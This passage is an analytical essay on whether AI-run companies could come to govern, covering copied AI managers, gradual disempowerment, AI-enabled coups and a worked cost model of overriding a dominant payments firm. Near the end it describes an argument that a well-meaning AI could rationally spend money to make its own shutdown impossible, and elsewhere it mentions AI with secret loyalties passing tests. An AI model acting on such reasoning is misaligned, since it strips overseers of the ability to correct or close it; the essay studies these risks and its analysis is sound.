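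The copies would then pool what they learned. Suppose one copy is bargaining with a chip maker and discovers that the company has idle factories. A human buyer might put this in a report that few colleagues read. A central AI, which Patel calls mega-Sundar, would learn of the idle factories and could tell every copy that buys chips. A successful firm could also reproduce itself. Patel takes this point from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that human companies cannot reproduce themselves because people are not easily copied.

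Coase's theory predicts larger firms when managing becomes cheaper, and Patel also expects firms to grow. He does not think one firm would inevitably absorb the economy, because a company's internal plans need the outside check of profits and losses. A firm that had few rivals and made nearly everything it needed would get that check late or not at all.

Patel also thinks copying would end conflicts of interest between a company and its staff, because every manager would be the same AI pursuing the same plan. But he expects a worse conflict between the AI and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing about what it was doing. In Aghion and Tirole's model, if the board has its own information in 1% of decisions instead of 10%, and the AI in 99% instead of 90%, the AI's proposals settle 98% of decisions (0.99 × 0.99) instead of 81%.

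### Shared mistakes, computing bills and concrete

Copies of one AI make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 30,000 human managers has a 5% chance of misreading a new kind of contract. If they judge independently, about 1,500 will get it wrong, and their colleagues may notice. If the managers are instead 30,000 copies of one AI, there is a 5% chance that they all get it wrong and a 95% chance that none do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a firm can survive 1,500 bad contracts more easily than 30,000. The real difference would be smaller, because human managers copy each other too. A firm could also have different models check each other, though it would then lose some of the perfect communication that Patel counts on.

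A firm that copies its managers therefore needs them to be both clever and reliable. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper co-written by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that proposes measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. In CEO-Bench, the simulated software company, the same model could make millions in one run and go bankrupt in another.

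Computing could also cost more than it earned. Patel suggests that Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on running mega-Sundar, about the 2024 net profit of its parent company, Alphabet. The spending would pay for itself only if better decisions brought in another $100 billion a year, and Patel does not estimate how quickly the benefit would shrink as spending rose. If the hundredth billion still bought much better decisions, the richest firm would pull further ahead, but if most of the benefit came from the first billion, many firms could afford that much.

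Better decisions also would not make concrete set faster or keep a planning office open for longer. Robots could remove some of the physical limits. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. They add that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

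These objections make it less certain that Patel's firm would come to dominate, but it still could. Even then, it would not govern anyone as long as a government could overrule it.

### Influence that depends on being needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of governments and markets without any AI seizing power. They say economies and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because both depend on people's work and so cannot neglect them too badly. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends, and voters and customers also find it harder to steer.

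Companies need workers, and because workers spend their wages, companies have a reason to make what they want. As AI replaces workers, people have less to spend and that reason weakens. Companies that keep people on anyway lose business to those that do not. The state needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, but a state with AI officials and AI weapons, funded by taxes on AI companies, could function without its citizens' help.

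Companies' economic power and political influence each make the other harder to resist. A government might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If they block the law, they grow richer and can spend more on both.

A company that pays a large share of a government's revenue might influence it without lobbying. If the company paid 5% of that revenue, closing it for 200 days would cost the treasury about 3% of a year's income. If it paid 40%, the same closure would cost about 22%, not counting any harm to its customers. Ministers would hesitate to close it even if nobody had threatened them.

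*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government with oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which get most of their income from oil and so have less reason to look after their people. It urges governments to pass a token tax, a charge on AI use measured in the small units of text that models process, before they lose the incentive to do so.

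The comparison is only partly right. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend much of their oil income on their citizens, who lack political power more than they lack money. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which supports the advice to act early. But a token tax would make the treasury more dependent on AI companies, so it could worsen the problem it is meant to solve.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, defends Kulveit and colleagues but puts less weight on taxes than they do. He thinks ordinary people have leverage mainly because they can stop work or rebel, and expects AI to take away both options. He also stresses that people could lose control even if the AIs obey their instructions and never cooperate against humans.

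By Mowshowitz's account, Tyler Cowen objected that people would own the AIs and therefore control them. Mowshowitz replied that owners would let AIs act alone, because those who insisted on approving everything would lose to those who did not. He suggests adding this to the paper's assumptions, and the whole thesis depends on it. The software company that told its developers to double their output offers some support, since it let more code through without human review. But that company could restore human review whenever it liked, while Mowshowitz's argument requires owners who would lose to competitors if they did so.

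People may also hand over their judgement one conversation at a time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, suggests how this could lead to the larger loss of control. Teams of people and AI could outcompete people working without AI, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, replies in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues' account leaves out politics. He objects that every feedback loop in it makes matters worse, even though people organise, governments change course and countries adopt technology at different speeds. He expects serious conflict to begin before AI is advanced enough to cause the predicted losses, because people act on what they think is coming, as bank customers do when a rumour starts a run on a healthy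 bank.

This is a fair criticism. California passed its law on automated dismissals within a year of the governor's veto of an earlier version, and Germany made Amazon change its terms for sellers worldwide. But Jedlička makes a stronger case that people will resist than that they will succeed. The Pullman boycott stopped trains in 1894 because trains needed crews, and the strikers still lost. If AI had run the trains, a walkout would not have stopped them. Protest will have more force while companies and armies still need the protesters.

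### Ordinary controls

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that companies would give up control to AI. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to stay under human control because, they argue, poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business.

They prefer audits, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a limit, and actions that people can reverse. They think requiring a person to approve every action would end in rubber-stamping or lose out to a less safe method. They would also give each AI access only to what its task requires. For example, an electricity company might let its AI set prices within a range but give it no access to the switches that cut customers off.

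Narayanan and Kapoor also address the risk that two firms will stop checking their AIs because each fears losing business to the other. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers once competed by cutting back on safety, until regulators made the companies bear the cost. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was the most careful and did best, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that social media turned out worse, because the harm a feed causes is hard to prove and regulators acted slowly.

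The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive users will set the pace. Hospitals are slow to adopt official prediction tools, but a study the paper cites found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The paper predicts that the users who matter most will be AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so they do not directly answer the point about armed forces.

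*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that this exchange mostly missed the point of viewing AI that way. On this view, AI causes harm when somebody puts it to use, which gives society many chances to intervene. The guide argues that the limits on an AI's power should lie outside it, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in May 2026 that much of the evidence fitted their view, since American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But those figures measure jobs and output, not who makes a company's decisions. Narayanan seems to expect large changes in who makes them. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, understands him to have predicted in an interview that AI would take over most of the decisions of Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive.

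Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that a company might be large enough to do enormous damage before its carelessness drove it out of business. They would prevent this by keeping power dispersed and making society more resilient. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that a careless AI-run firm would grow to dominate a market. It is less reassuring about a company such as SpaceX or Amazon, which became dominant under human managers and could later hand decisions to AI.

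### A loyal staff and a human ruler

Davidson and colleagues, of the research group Forethought, worry instead that a person or small group could use AI to take power. They argue that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI systems loyal to a single leader could replace these people. An AI could also pass its tests while secretly serving whoever had tampered with its training. Finally, a few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into military systems.

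Their report is about seizing a state, usually with some control of its armed forces. A firm that ruled through people's dependence on it would not need soldiers, but an obedient staff would still help its owner. If Reuters' sources are right, Elon Musk had to order an engineer to cut Starlink coverage around Kherson in 2022. The engineer could have refused, resigned or warned Kyiv, but an AI trained only to obey Musk would have done none of these.

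The danger exists even if the AI has no aims of its own. Davidson and colleagues point out that an AI perfectly aligned with one person would make a coup easier. Training an AI to obey its owner makes it less likely to pursue its own ends, but also more useful to an owner who wants to rule.

In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Davidson proposed giving work to AIs that follow the law and the company's rules and report suspicious activity to several powerful people, instead of AIs that simply obey the chief executive. This would restore some of the protection that human staff provide. It would also give influence to whoever writes the AIs' rules, which is what worried the Pentagon about Anthropic.

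If a single dominant firm came to govern in the near term, its ruler would more likely be a human than the AI. Human rule requires an owner who wants power and a staff that obeys, while AI rule requires that owners and developers can no longer correct the AI. But an owner who approves 98% of a loyal AI's proposals without reading them leaves most of the governing to the AI.

### Ten companies and one model

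Governments often respond to a dominant company by helping its rivals, but the rivals may run on the same AI. Suppose ten payment companies each have 10% of a market, and eight of them rent one developer's model. A competition authority would see ten companies, but the developer could change the behavior of 80% of the market in an afternoon by updating the model, or disrupt all eight companies by withdrawing it.

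The eight companies might also act alike without anyone telling them to. If the model classified a certain kind of shop as a fraud risk, all eight could reject such a shop for the same reason. They could settle on similar high fees in the same way. In RealPage's case, prosecutors could cite the private data it collected from competing landlords. It would be harder to accuse eight companies of collusion if they had merely bought the same product.

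A developer could exploit this. Davidson and colleagues warn that a whole AI workforce could inherit a secret loyalty from a few compromised systems, because each generation of AI helps build the next. They recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, but this would help only if the suppliers' models were also independent.

A developer that used its power openly would soon lose customers. The Pentagon largely replaced Anthropic within months, and a payment company could probably switch as quickly. Customers would be much slower to leave if they had not noticed the developer's influence, such as a slight preference for its business partners in millions of small decisions. So far there is no evidence that any developer has ruled a market in this way.

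### The price of an override

Whether a firm rules in practice depends on what it would cost to stop it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI-run company handles most of a country's payments. It raises its fees and cuts off shops that complain, which costs the public $10 billion a year. Ministers could close it tomorrow, but the country would lose $300 million a day in trade until a replacement was ready, which would take 200 days and cost $5 billion.

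Closing the company would therefore cost 200 × $300 million + $5 billion, or $65 billion. If ministers look five years ahead, leaving it alone would cost 5 × $10 billion, or $50 billion, so they leave it alone. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Cost of closing the company | Cost of leaving it alone | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $65 billion | $50 billion | Leave it alone |
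| A replacement takes 120 days | $41 billion | $50 billion | Close it |
| Rivals can carry half the payments, halving the daily loss | $35 billion | $50 billion | Close it |
| The company does $15 billion of harm a year | $65 billion | $75 billion | Close it |
| Ministers look ten years ahead | $65 billion | $100 billion | Close it |

The answer reverses if a replacement takes less than 150 days, the daily loss falls below $225 million, or the yearly harm exceeds $13 billion. Rivals running on the same model might stop working at the same time, and then the third row would not apply.

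A company that knew these figures could take nearly $13 billion a year from the public before closing it became worthwhile. It could also make itself harder to replace, for instance by keeping its records in a format that only its own software can read. Each extra 30 days of replacement time would add $9 billion to the cost of closing it, and so let it take another $1.8 billion a year.

Ministers would do better to build the replacement while the company keeps running. They would accept about $5.5 billion of harm during the 200 days and spend $5 billion on the new system, for a total of about $10.5 billion. The Pentagon did something similar with Anthropic.

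The plan could fail if the company found out and cut off the country at once, because the country would then bear the full $65 billion cost. Even so, building an alternative would cost less on average than doing nothing unless the chance of retaliation exceeded about 72%. To rule for long, a company would therefore need not only a large market share but also a way to stop the government from preparing an alternative, by threatening it or persuading officials that they did not need one.

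Seizing an AI-run company might be easier than seizing one run by people. If its AI obeys the legal owner, a court could transfer ownership and payments might continue. But if the AI obeys only the founder, or nobody outside the company understands how it works, the police could seize the building without gaining a working payment system.

Real ministers would not have such neat figures. They would also have to weigh losses this month against harm spread over years, and deaths against money if the company ran hospitals or power stations. Much of their information about the likely damage might come from the company.

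### If the firm governed well

Suppose the company did none of this harm. Its AI is aligned with the public's interests, its fees are low, payments never fail, and the government could not have done as well. The case for leaving it in charge is that people would be better off, and this is strongest where the state is corrupt or violent. If a dictator ordered the company to cut off his opponents, most people would be glad that he could not enforce the order.

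The obvious objection is that nobody agreed to this. Cowen defends private employers on the grounds that workers can leave, but the people who depend on this company cannot. People don't choose the state they are born under either, but citizens of a democracy can vote to change who runs it. A parliament could also authorise a company to run the payment system, much as many parliaments let unelected central bankers set interest rates. Such delegation is acceptable largely because parliament can change the law and take the power back.

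Even if the company ruled kindly, it could be unaccountable to the people it governed, and so a private government in Elizabeth Anderson's sense. It could offer appeals and compensation, but it would be judging complaints against itself, as Amazon does with its sellers. It would also hold most of the evidence about whether it was governing well. Average figures could look excellent while a minority lost all access to payments.

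The objection from reversibility applies even to someone who cares only about welfare. Suppose the company makes the public $10 billion a year better off than a government system would. Each year it has a 3% chance of going wrong, perhaps because of a bad update or a new owner, and from then on it makes the public $30 billion a year worse off. The chance that it goes wrong within 30 years is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%.

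If the government can replace the company after one bad year, and the replacement does as well as an ordinary government system, the public gains about $176 billion on average over the 30 years. If nobody can replace an equally good company, the public loses about $125 billion on average. The public would still gain from permanent rule if the yearly chance of the company going wrong were below about 1.9%, but people would have to know the chance was that low before giving up the power to replace it.

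An aligned AI might not preserve that power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI, with no competitors and no harmful goal, could find it rational to take control of the human override while respecting people's welfare. In the payments example, the AI might estimate a 5% chance each year that ministers would close it by mistake. If each closure cost $65 billion, the expected loss would be $3.25 billion a year. Spending $1 billion a year to make closure impossible would look worthwhile and would lower nobody's income, so an AI that counted only material welfare would see little wrong with it.

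People might also lose the power through convenience. *Human empowerment in an AI society* observes that when a central body does everything for people, they have less reason to understand how things work or to use the power they still have. A government that had relied on a flawless payment system for twenty years might have nobody left who could build another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic way to regain it, and notes that they could still be prosperous.

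A company that wanted to serve the public could prevent this. It could publish its data formats, pay to keep a rival system ready, and hand over the service for a day each year to show that others could run it. If the handovers worked, the government could overrule the company and bear the consequences, so the arrangement would no longer be private rule.
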